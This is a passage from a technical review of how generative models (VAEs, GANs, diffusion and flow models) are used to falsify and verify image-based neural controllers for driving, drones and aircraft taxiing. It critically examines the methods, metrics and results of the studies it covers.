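A detector does not solve the problem either, because a car at motorway speed still has to act after the detector rejects a picture. SelfOracle's record on invalid pictures also gives little reason to rely on it as the only protection. Even static can occur in practice. Riccio and Tonella note that a faulty camera can corrupt pixels and that attackers can do so deliberately, which is why they consider pixel-level tests more relevant to security than to ordinary function.

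*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides closed-loop evidence on this question from tests of four lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator. The simulator computed the car's motion while other networks, each trained to imitate a diffusion model, repainted its images as, for example, a desert or a night scene. The diffusion models themselves were too slow to do the repainting during the runs.

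The three repainting methods differed in how much they could change the picture. Instruction editing changes the whole picture to follow a written command. Inpainting keeps the road pixels and replaces the surroundings. A refined version of inpainting also smooths the result while following the original edges. People rated the refined pictures the most realistic and the instruction-edited ones the least.

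A validator compared the outline of the road before and after repainting and rejected pictures in which the outline had changed. This check is narrower than a VAE's, and its results were closer to human judgments. It rejected 20 of the 23 pairs of pictures in which people found that the road had changed, but it also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs that people accepted.

Baresi and colleagues used a VAE's reconstruction error to sort conditions by their distance from the training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were closest, followed by autumn, winter and desert scenes, and then by night, forest and dust storm scenes. Each cell in the table is the total number of collisions and lane departures in 12 runs.

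| Repainting method | Close to the data | Further away | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 |

Both sides can find support in the total of 600 failures. More than 60 per cent occurred at night, in forests or in dust storms, conditions a car may well encounter. But 411 of the 600 came from the least realistic method, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the poor pictures themselves may have misled the networks. The refined method gives the fairest comparison. Its failures rise from 22 in the closest conditions to 50 in the furthest, so unfamiliar scenes do seem to cause real problems, but far less than the sevenfold rise under instruction editing would suggest.

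Retraining is another way to judge whether such pictures are useful. After further training on a mixture of original and repainted pictures, the networks made 35 per cent fewer errors on average in the simulator's own weather and lighting, and up to 82 per cent fewer in fog. What they learned from the repainted pictures therefore carried over to scenes that had not been repainted. Baresi and colleagues do not separate the effect of the realistic pictures from that of the crude ones, so the result does not show that the crude ones helped.

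On this evidence, some off-distribution counter-examples are real failures. Pixel patterns that no working camera could produce are false alarms, unless the requirement covers sensor faults or attacks. But a failure on a road at night matters even if the training set contains no night images, because the camera records such scenes every evening and a correct steering command exists. A VAE validator may reject both kinds of input because it measures distance from the training data. To test night driving with a learned generator, engineers must add night recordings to its training set or, like Baresi and colleagues, create night scenes with a model trained on a much wider range of images.

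## A generator placed in front of the network: the DFV study

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) introduces distribution-based falsification and verification, or DFV. The method joins a trained generator to the network under test and searches the combination as if it were one network, so the search can try only pictures that the generator can produce. This keeps the search away from implausible pictures, whereas a validator rejects them only after the search has spent time producing them.

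The idea comes from conventional software testing. Engineers often describe a program's surroundings in an environment model, such as a simulation or a set of logical rules, so that a checking tool ignores situations that cannot arise. Nobody can write such a model by hand for the view from a drone's camera, so Toledo and colleagues learned one from the network's training images.

### The algorithm

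DFV needs a network $N$, a property that $N$ should have, a generator $M$, and an existing tool that looks for violations. The property consists of a precondition $\varphi_X$ on the input and a postcondition $\varphi_Y$, which the output must satisfy whenever the input meets the precondition. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a VAE or a GAN on the network's training inputs. Keep only the VAE's decoder or the GAN's generator, and freeze its weights. This is $M$, which turns a latent vector $z$ with $d$ coordinates into a picture.
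2. Connect the output of $M$ to the input of $N$, which gives a combined network $N'(z) = N(M(z))$.
3. Restate the property over latent vectors. It now requires that
$$\forall z \in [-c, c]^d:\quad \varphi_X(M(z)) \rightarrow \varphi_Y(N'(z)),$$
where the radius $c$ limits how far each coordinate may move from zero.
4. Run the tool on the combined network and the new property.
5. If the tool returns a violating vector $z$, decode it and report the picture $M(z)$ as the counter-example.

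The tools need no modification, because placing a decoder in front of a network only adds layers to it. They do need a bounded search region, and the tools that Toledo and colleagues used accept only linear constraints on that region. A ball around the origin would fit the normal distribution better than a box, but the constraint that defines the ball, $\sum_i z_i^2 \leq c^2$, is quadratic.

Each property in the study specifies which outputs are acceptable for a single picture, without reference to time. The study does not simulate the drone's movement, so a violation shows that the network gave one bad output, but not whether the drone would recover on the next picture.

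A counter-example found by falsification is trustworthy if the generator produces only plausible pictures, even if it misses some kinds. Verification, which tries to prove that no violation exists, instead requires the generator to produce every plausible picture, even if it adds some implausible ones. A trained VAE or GAN is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

Toledo and colleagues present DFV as the first approach to use environment models for falsifying and verifying neural networks. However, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) had already applied a verifier to a similar combination, in which the decoder of an autoencoder with 32 or 64 latent dimensions feeds a network that detects attributes in pictures of faces. DFV added a general method for using tools that other groups had written, including falsifiers.

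### Clothing images

The first experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a small network that sorts them into ten classes. The network gives each class a score, and the 20 properties compare these scores. Ten of them, called type A, apply when a particular class has the highest score. One requires that whenever the network classifies a picture as a sneaker,

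$$|N_{\text{sneaker}}(x) - N_{\text{shirt}}(x)| > |N_{\text{sneaker}}(x) - N_{\text{sandal}}(x)|.$$

The sneaker's score must be closer to the sandal's than to the shirt's. A property like this doesn't require a correct label for the generated picture, so it avoids the changes of class that spoiled many of Sinvad's tests on house numbers.

The ten type B properties make the same kind of comparison for every picture, whichever class has the highest score. Removing the condition on the highest score makes them stricter, although Toledo and colleagues call them weaker, and ordinary pictures can violate them. Suppose the network gives a picture of a sandal a score of 10 for sandal, 4 for sneaker and 1 for shirt. The sneaker score is closer to the shirt score than to the sandal score, which violates the type B version of the property above even though the network has recognised the sandal. A realistic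 counter-example to a type B property may therefore reveal no fault.

Four of the seven tools are falsifiers that began as adversarial attacks. FGSM takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, BIM and PGD (projected gradient descent) take several smaller ones, and DeepFool estimates the smallest input change that crosses a decision boundary. An earlier program, DNNF, rewrites each property into a form these attacks can handle. The other three, Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum, are verifiers, which can return either a proof or a counter-example.

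The verifiers accept only small networks, and only VeriNet supported activation functions other than the rectified linear unit. The generator was therefore a small VAE with two latent coordinates and a decoder with one hidden layer of 24 neurons. Toledo and colleagues replaced the usual sigmoid function on its output with a piecewise linear function that is 0 up to −2, rises in a straight line to 1 at 2, and stays at 1 after that. Each tool ran five times on every property, with a radius of 3 and a limit of one hour per run.

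To score the realism of a counter-example, they used mean reconstruction similarity (MRS). A larger reference VAE $V$, trained on the same clothing pictures, rebuilds the picture $x$ many times. The results differ slightly because the encoder draws a random latent vector each time. The score is the average similarity between the picture and its reconstructions,

$$\mathrm{MRS}(x, V) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SSIM}(V(x), x), \qquad N = 100.$$

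The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows. For a picture $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\hat\mu + C_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat x} + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \hat\mu^2 + C_1)(\sigma^2 + \hat\sigma^2 + C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are the mean brightnesses, $\sigma^2$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variances, $\sigma_{x\hat x}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. Identical pictures score 1. If $x$ is static, the reference VAE returns something smooth that doesn't follow the static's pattern, so the covariance and the score are close to zero.

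The counter-examples had a median MRS below 0.1 without the generator; with it, the median was above 0.6 for each of the seven tools. The falsifiers' original counter-examples looked like random noise, and the verifiers' looked like blocks of similar grey with no recognisable object. Most of those found with the generator looked somewhat like boots, trousers or sandals.

The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* gives the number of each tool's 100 runs that ended in a violation or reached the time limit.

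| Tool | Violations without DFV | Violations with DFV | Timeouts without DFV | Timeouts with DFV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 74 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM | 73 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 71 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD | 85 | 71 | 15 | 29 |
| Neurify | 59 | 7 | 40 | 93 |
| VeriNet | 49 | 2 | 51 | 98 |
| nnenum | 61 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The falsifiers found somewhat fewer violations with the generator, as expected in a smaller search region. For two properties, the tools found counter-examples only without the generator, and Toledo and colleagues argue that those were probably invalid. For another property, the tools found counter-examples only with the generator. An unrestricted search can also reach any image the generator can make, so the generator must have helped the tools find a violation they had overlooked.

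Two of the verifiers, Neurify and VeriNet, timed out on nearly every problem once the decoder was in place, even though it had only 24 hidden neurons. Toledo and colleagues report that DFV had no major effect on running times, but they compared only runs that found a counter-example, which excludes these timeouts.

Toledo and colleagues report a more encouraging result for the third verifier, nnenum. They say it proved 25 problems with the generator, involving properties they had not expected any verifier to prove for all possible pictures. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs, perhaps five properties proved in all five runs. However, the appendix lists 25 nnenum results under "unknown" and none under "unsat", the usual label for a proof. A mistake in the column headings could explain this conflict.

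Even if all 25 proofs are sound, they cover very few pictures. The generator has two latent coordinates, so its pictures form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional pixel space. A proof over this surface guarantees nothing about a real shirt whose picture lies near the surface but not on it. Toledo and colleagues call for further work to establish that a generator represents the data faithfully before anyone relies on such proofs.

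### The drone controller

The DroNet network steers a four-rotor drone. It takes a 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. With about 475,000 neurons, it was too large for the verifiers, so Toledo and colleagues tested it with PGD alone.

Its ten properties relate the network's two outputs, the steering angle and the probability of collision. If the predicted probability is 0.1 or less, the steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the limit is 10 degrees, and it rises by 10 degrees for each further tenth, up to 90 degrees for the highest probabilities. The properties are meant to keep the drone from turning sharply when nothing is in its way. As with the type B properties, a violation need not be a fault, because a bend in a clear road can also require a turn of more than 5 degrees.

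This experiment compared a VAE and a GAN on the same controller. Both had 512 latent coordinates, and each condition had five runs on each of the ten properties.

| | No generator | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, of 50 | 50 | 28 | 9 |
| Properties violated, of 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Median time to a violation, seconds | 321 | 146 | 259 |

The differences in MRS, with a convolutional VAE as the reference model, were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Counter-examples scored at most 0.11 when found without a generator and at least 0.42 when found with one. PGD returned noise without a generator, but with the VAE it returned blurry scenes containing roads, trees and horizon lines. The GAN's pictures had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features, so they were not clearly more realistic than the VAE's on this data set.

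Chance in the individual runs explains little of the gap between the two generators. PGD ran five times on each property. With the VAE, it violated six properties, succeeding in 28 of the 30 runs on them. With the GAN, it violated two, succeeding in 9 of 10 runs. With either generator, every run on the remaining properties failed.

The GAN's count may be lower because of mode collapse, which would have hidden failures on the missing kinds of scene. Alternatively, blur may have inflated the VAE's count. The optimiser may also have had more difficulty with the GAN. A counter-example must put the collision probability into a band 0.1 wide and the steering angle outside its limit at the same time, and the gradient has to pass through the generator to achieve both. Besides being trained differently, the networks differed in architecture and size. The VAE's decoder was fully connected, with about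 4,600 neurons, and the GAN's generator was convolutional, with 3.84 million.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. Feeding DroNet random pictures from each generator, without any search, would have shown whether blur alone causes violations, and measuring each generator's coverage would have tested for mode collapse. Whatever the explanation, an engineer using the same search method on the same controller would have reported two violated properties with the GAN alone and six with the VAE alone.

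### Judging one VAE with another

MRS measures how well a VAE can rebuild a picture, and most of the pictures scored in this study came from another VAE trained on the same data. The two models may share weaknesses. Both tend to produce smooth pictures, which are easy to rebuild. For example, if the reference VAE rebuilds a blank grey picture as a blank of the same grey, the SSIM score is 1, even though the picture looks nothing like a shirt.

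The clothing results show a sign of this bias, as most counter-examples found with DFV scored higher than the median real test picture. Toledo and colleagues take this as evidence that the counter-examples come from the data distribution, but a generated picture can hardly be more realistic than a typical real one. A simpler explanation is that real clothing has prints, folds and textures that the reference VAE fails to reconstruct, while the output of a 24-neuron decoder has very few.

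Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that there are many other ways to judge a counter-example's relevance. They answer that MRS adapts an established measure, the error a VAE makes in rebuilding a picture, which other researchers use to detect unfamiliar data. They also computed that error directly, made the reference VAE for the clothing pictures much larger than the generators it was used to assess, and published the drone pictures so that readers can inspect them. They left studies with human judges for later. The GAN provides a partial check, because no VAE produced its counter-examples and they also scored far above the noise.

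*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the journal version of the Sinvad study, reports that the pictures a VAE can produce agree well with what people consider realistic. This evidence doesn't depend on a second VAE. The audit with 220 assessors gave less favourable results for both Sinvad's ImageNet pictures and validators based on VAEs.

MRS is good enough to support the study's main claim. The difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.6 is the difference between static and pictures with recognisable structure, which anyone can confirm by eye. Much smaller differences, such as those between VAEs, could reflect smoothness as easily as realism.

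### Latent size, depth and radius

Smaller differences like those are the main evidence on how to design the generator. Toledo and colleagues trained 90 VAEs on the clothing pictures, with 1 to 32 latent coordinates, one, two or four hidden layers, and 16 to 256 neurons per layer. They ran PGD five times on each VAE for all 20 properties.

Changing the number of latent coordinates had a modest effect on MRS, with medians between 0.65 and 0.75. The number of counter-examples varied more, from 866 to 1,306 out of a possible 1,500 per latent size. Generators with one or two coordinates scored slightly higher because they produced a few kinds of picture and did them well. Those with more coordinates produced more variety, including odd mixtures such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt. Beyond eight coordinates, neither measure changed much.

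Depth mattered more. Among the generators with eight coordinates, the median MRS was 0.58 with one hidden layer, 0.68 with two and 0.79 with four. The deeper generators also led to fewer counter-examples. In their summary, Toledo and colleagues advise using fewer layers both for higher quality and for more counter-examples. The data support the advice on counter-examples but contradict the advice on quality, which is probably a slip. An engineer who follows the measurements would add layers for realism and accept fewer counter-examples.

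The results for the radius are harder to interpret. Toledo and colleagues varied the radius $c$ from 0.25 to 4, using the VAE with eight coordinates and two layers of 256 neurons. At 0.25, PGD found 25 counter-examples in 100 runs, with a median MRS of 0.80. At 1.25 it found 95, and the median MRS fell to 0.68. At larger radii the score rose again, to more than 0.75 at a radius of 4, and did not differ significantly from the score at 0.25. Their advice to choose a smaller radius for better pictures therefore holds only for part of the range.

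This recovery is surprising, because a larger box includes latent vectors further from those the decoder was trained on. Perhaps the decoder's output saturates there and produces plain black-and-white silhouettes, which the reference VAE can reconstruct easily. If so, the rise is another effect of the measure and is only weak evidence of realism.

### How much of the distribution the box holds

Toledo and colleagues write that a ball of radius $c$ contains all points within $c$ standard deviations of the mean, and that choosing $c = 5$ covers 99.99994 per cent of the normal distribution. That figure is correct for one latent coordinate. With more coordinates, the same ball holds a smaller share of the distribution, because the squared distance from the origin is a sum of more squares and so tends to be larger.

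In contrast, a box of radius 3 holds a share of $0.9973^d$, because the coordinates are independent and each lies between −3 and 3 with probability 0.9973. The table compares the two shapes. Its last two columns give the distance from the origin of a typical latent vector, $\sqrt{d}$, and of a corner of the box, $3\sqrt{d}$.

| Coordinates $d$ | Share in a box of radius 3 | Share in a ball of radius 5 | Typical distance | Distance of a corner |
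|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.99994% | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.9996% | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 32 | 91.7% | 19% | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| 512 | 25% | practically 0 | 22.6 | 67.9 |

The drone generators take inputs with 512 dimensions, and a ball of radius 5 contains less than $10^{-231}$ of the input distribution. A box of radius 3 leaves out three quarters of the vectors that the generator would receive in ordinary use, because at least one of the 512 coordinates usually exceeds 3 in magnitude. A box of radius 5 would contain 99.97 per cent of them.

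The box is too large in another respect, because its corners lie far outside the region the decoder was trained on. This hardly matters in two dimensions. If the codes of the 60,000 training pictures follow the normal distribution, about seven of them lie further from the origin than the corners of a box of radius 3. In eight dimensions, the probability that a code lies further out than the corners is about two in a trillion. In 512 dimensions, even a point chosen uniformly from the box typically lies 39 units from the origin, and the probability that a vector drawn from the normal distribution lies that far out is below $10^{-100}$.

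Falsifiers are likely to end up near the corners. FGSM changes every coordinate by the same amount, so a full step from the centre of the box ends at a corner. More generally, a function that is roughly linear in $z$ reaches its minimum over a box at a corner. A search there faces the same difficulty as a search over pixels.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) reports this problem in practice. Verification tools tended to return extreme points of the permitted latent set, and these often decoded to pictures unlike the data, even when the set was supposed to contain only the most typical 1 per cent. The paper's Laplace latent distribution illustrates why. The permitted set consists of vectors whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most some limit. With 100 coordinates, the limit for the most typical 1 per cent is about 78, so the set includes a vector with one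 coordinate of 78 and zeros elsewhere, whereas the largest coordinate in an ordinary sample is about 5.

As a remedy, they concentrated the latent distribution closer to the origin, which gave better samples. Their generator was a flow model, a network that can run in both directions and assigns exactly one latent vector to every picture. The density of a picture $x$ is then

$$p_D(x) = p_B(F^{-1}(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial F^{-1}}{\partial x}\right|,$$

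where $F$ turns latent vectors into pictures and $p_B$ is the latent density. Abu Zaid and colleagues built $F$ from layers that keep the determinant constant, so a more probable latent vector always gives a more probable picture. A VAE or GAN offers no such guarantee. The price is that a flow needs as many latent coordinates as the picture has pixels. Their verification experiments used digits of 10 by 10 pixels, with 100 coordinates, and DroNet's pictures would need 40,000.

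The problem may be smaller for a VAE than its number of coordinates suggests, because a VAE often leaves some of them unused, and moving an unused coordinate to the edge of the box doesn't change the picture. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) trained a VAE with six coordinates on simple shapes that vary in five features, and one coordinate encoded nothing. The VAE for the drone pictures may likewise have used far fewer than its 512 coordinates. A GAN's training, unlike a VAE's, includes no term that encourages it to ignore coordinates.

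### Later work from the same group

The Virginia group's later studies also test single pictures. They replace the box with a more suitable region, and later the VAE with a larger generator.

*Input Distribution Coverage* measures how thoroughly a set of tests covers the data. It starts from the fact that vectors from a normal distribution in many dimensions lie in a thin shell around the origin. Their squared distance from the origin follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to compute the inner and outer radii of a shell that holds any chosen share of the vectors. For 512 coordinates, a shell between about 20.8 and 24.4 holds 99 per cent of them, whereas a box of radius 3 includes points at every distance from the origin up to 67.9.

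The method divides each latent coordinate into intervals of equal probability and counts the combinations of intervals that the tests cover within the shell. Dola and colleagues first use a separate detector to remove unfamiliar pictures, because an encoder returns a latent vector for any picture, including static. Without this step, static would count towards coverage, as it did in older neuron-based measures.

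*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the measure to generate tests. Its program builds a list of latent vectors in which, for any three coordinates, every feasible combination of intervals occurs at least once. In one example, there are nine coordinates with 20 intervals each. Any three of them have 8,000 combinations, and each vector covers only one of these, so the list needs at least 8,000 vectors before the program excludes combinations outside the shell. The list depends only on the number of coordinates and the settings, so testers can reuse it with another generator of the same latent size.

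Testers can also use the shell to target rare inputs. Its outermost part, such as the region between 99.99 and 99.9999 per cent of the distribution, contains latent vectors that the generator would seldom receive by chance. CIT4DNN achieved nine times Sinvad's coverage, found 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs it found 111 times as many faults, partly because Sinvad does not try to produce them. However, a rare latent vector does not necessarily decode to a rare picture. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents another test generator of this type.

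*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) returned to properties like those of DFV, now with meaningful preconditions. The original algorithm allows a precondition, but its experiments didn't use one because nobody could express a condition such as "a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front, and in the same lane" in terms of pixels. Toledo and colleagues had already mentioned that one could instead train a generator to produce only pictures that meet the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues did this with Flux, a text-to-image diffusion model with 12 billion parameters. For each requirement, they selected the training pictures that met its precondition and fine-tuned a small set of additional weights on them, using the precondition as the caption.

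One of the four data sets in the DFV study consists of 10,885 camera pictures from a driving simulator, and seven requirements for it come from Virginia's traffic law. The network under test returns steering and acceleration for one picture. Before fine-tuning, Flux produced traffic scenes with the wrong camera position and cars on the wrong side. The study measures realism with the kernel inception distance, which compares two sets of pictures by features that a separate pretrained network extracts. This avoids judging one VAE by another. The distance is lower when the sets are more alike, and fine-tuning reduced it from 0.11–0.31 to 0.03–0.05 for the driving requirements. According to automatic classifiers, 82 per cent of the driving pictures met their preconditions.

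The study ran 1,000 tests on each requirement and repeated this ten times. Four driving requirements, all about steering, produced few or no failures, while the three about acceleration produced many more. Several of the researchers inspected 30 failing pictures for each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90 per cent. These cases covered eight requirements for digits, faces and driving, because two of the face requirements fell below 90 per cent with both of their generators. They judged all the pictures realistic, though they were assessing their own system.

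Their inspection shows that a realistic picture can still be a bad test. One requirement states that the car must accelerate if its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. All 30 failing pictures for this requirement showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues suspect that the generator had not learned the distance precisely. They removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training set and retrained it. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and that picture did not meet the precondition either.

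Mozumder and colleagues report that, for every requirement, false positives made up less than 11.5 per cent of all tests, including those that passed. For the green-light requirement the rate was 11.3 per cent, but the inspected sample suggests that nearly every failure was a false alarm. A developer who examined only the failing tests would have found nothing to repair in the driving network. By contrast, the failing pictures for the requirement to slow down for a red or yellow light did show a red light, often far down the road. The researchers suggest that a developer might respond by limiting this requirement to lights within 25 metres.

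## A conditional GAN as the camera: the aircraft taxiing study

A violation in the DFV study is one bad steering command for one picture. To find out whether a vehicle recovers from such a command, a tester needs pictures that change as the vehicle moves. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator that takes an aircraft's position and heading and returns a picture of the runway from that viewpoint. The generator replaces the camera in the simulated loop. They used it to verify the controller and suggest it could also be used to search for failures.

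### The aircraft and its steering law

The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Its state consists of the crosstrack position $p$, measured in metres from the centreline, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A camera on the wing takes pictures, which a program shrinks to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. A small network estimates the state from each picture, and a fixed law turns the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ into a steering angle $\phi$. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed the same system again and give its equations as

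$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi_k, \qquad \phi_k = -0.74\,\hat p_k - 0.44\,\hat\theta_k.$$

The speed $v$ is 5 metres per second, the distance $L$ between the front and rear wheels is 5 metres, and the time step $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds. The controller computes a new steering angle once a second and holds it for 20 steps. The control law makes sense only if its angles are in degrees, because in radians an aircraft 4 metres from the centreline would have to turn its front wheel by 2.96 radians, or 170 degrees.

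Suppose the aircraft is 4 metres to one side of the centreline and pointing straight down the runway. The table shows its motion over one second, first with a correct position estimate and then with an estimate that places it 8 metres from the centreline on the opposite side.

| | Correct estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated position | 4 m | −8 m |
| Steering angle | −2.96° | 5.92° |
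| Heading after one second | −2.96° | 5.94° |
| Position after one second | 3.88 m | 4.25 m |

One misleading picture does little harm. If the next picture gives correct estimates, the law commands −5.76 degrees, and a second later the aircraft is almost parallel to the runway again, 4.5 metres from the centreline. But if every picture misled the network in the same way, the aircraft would cross the edge after 4.9 seconds. A failure from this starting point therefore takes about five misleading pictures in a row, and whoever designs a test has to explain where such a series could come from.

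### Stress tests with pixel noise

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer had earlier added noise to the simulator's own pictures in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). They tested the taxiing controller on a Cessna in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a similar control law that set the rudder instead of the wheel. In 400 ordinary runs under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and at most about 1 metre.

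Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. At each step, the search adds the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood to its reward. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. The search therefore first learns to cause failures and then looks for more likely ones.

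Even a 128-pixel picture has too many possible disturbances for this kind of search. Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to one number per picture, $\delta$, whose magnitude limits how far any pixel may change. Marabou, a verification tool for neural networks, then computes the disturbance within that limit that most changes the rudder command in the direction given by the sign of $\delta$. The likelihood of a disturbance is the density of a normal distribution at $\delta$, so weaker disturbances count as more likely.

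The search found no failure when $\delta$ was 0.027 of the brightness range. At 0.028, about seven of 255 grey levels, it drove the aircraft off the taxiway after 26 pictures, and at 0.04 after 11. At 0.035, pushing the aircraft constantly in one direction wasn't enough. The search turned it right and then sharply left, and the swing carried it over the edge. With random noise under the same limit, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, even when the most effective of 5,000 random patterns was used for each picture.

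The likelihood in this method depends only on the strength of the noise and the number of pictures. The 11-picture failure has stronger noise than the 26-picture failure, but it counts as more likely because it is shorter (a log-likelihood of −98 versus −126). A pattern that resembles a skid mark and one that resembles static get the same score if their $\delta$ is the same.

The exact noise may never occur, but the attack also showed Julian and colleagues that the gaps between the centreline's painted dashes matter, and those gaps appear in ordinary pictures on every run. The noise had darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and it had its greatest effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap. When they repeated the attack from other points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only on runs where it crossed in a gap.

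### From states to pictures

Katz and colleagues replaced the whole picture instead of disturbing it. Their generator is a conditional GAN, a design that Mehdi Mirza and Simon Osindero introduced in 2014. Generator and discriminator both receive the state $s = (p, \theta)$ as an extra input, which changes the training objective to

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,s) \sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(x, s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s,z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(s,z), s))\big].$$

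The discriminator receives a picture and a state together, so it can recognise a realistic picture of the centreline 3 metres to the left as fake if the state puts the line 3 metres to the right. If it received only the picture, the generator could learn to produce realistic runway pictures unrelated to the aircraft's position.

The training set contained 10,000 simulator pictures, each with its recorded state. A two-dimensional latent vector $z$ accounts for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as which dashes are in view at different points along the runway. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs, $p$, $\theta$, $z_1$ and $z_2$, in which the 128 pixels are an internal layer.

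The first generator was still too large for the verification tools, so Katz and colleagues distilled it into a small network of fully connected layers and rectified linear units, trained to reproduce the large generator's pictures. The large generator supplies a target picture for every combination of state and latent vector, so the small network can learn by direct comparison, without a discriminator. However, it cannot learn kinds of picture that the large generator leaves out.

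Distillation seems to have lost little accuracy. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, compared both generators with 1,002 simulator pictures, using each picture's recorded state and the middle of the latent range. The root mean square error was 0.041 of the brightness range for both the large generator (2.76 million parameters) and the small one (232,000). The structural similarity was 0.855 for the large generator and 0.849 for the small one. The comparison slightly favours the small network, because its training drew on all 10,000 pictures, including these 1,002. The large network's weights were never published, so Akinwande and colleagues had to retrain it, and they left these pictures out of its training set.

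The generator's error of 0.041 is larger than the noise of 0.028 per pixel that Julian and colleagues used to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. But they used a verification tool to find the most damaging noise, and stronger random noise did almost no harm. Part of the generator's error also comes from fixing the latent vector, which leaves it no way to move the dashes. Even so, the taxiing network can react strongly to differences no larger than those between a generated picture and a real one, so a run on generated pictures may not match a run in the simulator.

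### Cells that the analysis could not settle

The four-input network is small enough to analyse for whole ranges of inputs at once. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a 128 by 128 grid. With the ranges Cai and colleagues give, 11 metres and 30 degrees to either side, each cell measures 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verification tool computes the smallest and largest steering angles over every state in the cell and every permitted latent vector. The program then uses the equations of motion to turn these limits into a rectangle of possible next states, marks every cell the rectangle touches, and repeats the calculation for the marked cells.

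When the analysis started from all positions within 10 metres of the centreline and all headings within 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrank and settled near the centreline within 16 seconds. Cai and colleagues reran the method and got 22 seconds. Katz and colleagues do not state the length of their time step, which may explain the difference.

The marked cells include every state the aircraft can reach on generated pictures, but they also include many it can't. The rectangle combines the extreme steering angles with the extreme headings, even when no single state in the cell produces both. A rectangle that touches only one corner of a cell also adds the entire cell. Both errors grow from step to step. In one example from Cai and colleagues, one starting cell led to 55 cells after two steps with the original method. A more exact analysis, which treated the two steps as one network,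 reduced this to 25. The final set near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240, but the analysis took 3,955 hours of computing.

If no chain of marked cells leads off the runway from a starting cell, the controller is safe from that cell for all pictures the generator can make. If a chain does lead off the runway, the result for that cell is inconclusive, because the chain may join pieces of different runs into a path that no single aircraft could follow. The chain is not a counter-example, since the analysis has produced no state or pictures to replay.

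A second benchmark by Cai and colleagues shows that nearly all inconclusive cells can turn out to be safe. A car must brake for a stationary vehicle, and a conditional GAN generates the camera image from the distance between them. Of 10,000 starting cells, they proved 2,669 safe, found failures in 3,463 by simulation and could not settle 3,868. Akinwande and colleagues later settled all 3,868 with the same generator, using about 1,030 GPU-hours. One contained a failure, and the rest were safe.

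An inconclusive cell can also be unsafe. A taxiing aircraft that starts 10 metres from the centreline, pointing 10 degrees outwards, will leave the runway even with perfect estimates. The control law commands a steering angle of −11.8 degrees, but the aircraft takes most of a second to straighten and drifts about 0.4 metres further out in that time. The analysis marks this cell the same way as one that is inconclusive only because of the analysis's own rounding.

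### The matching search for failures

Falsification can separate the two cases, because it runs one aircraft at a time. The search chooses the initial state and one latent vector for each picture. For a run of 16 seconds with one picture a second, the problem is

$$\min_{p_0,\,\theta_0,\,z_0,\ldots,z_{15}}\ \min_t\ \big(10 - |p_t|\big), \qquad z_k \in [-0.8,\, 0.8]^2.$$

The inner minimum is the robustness of the ten-metre requirement. The search has 34 unknowns, two for the initial state and 32 for the 16 latent vectors. Choosing the pixels directly would involve 2,050 unknowns. If the robustness found is negative, anyone can reproduce the run from the initial state and latent vectors that produced it.

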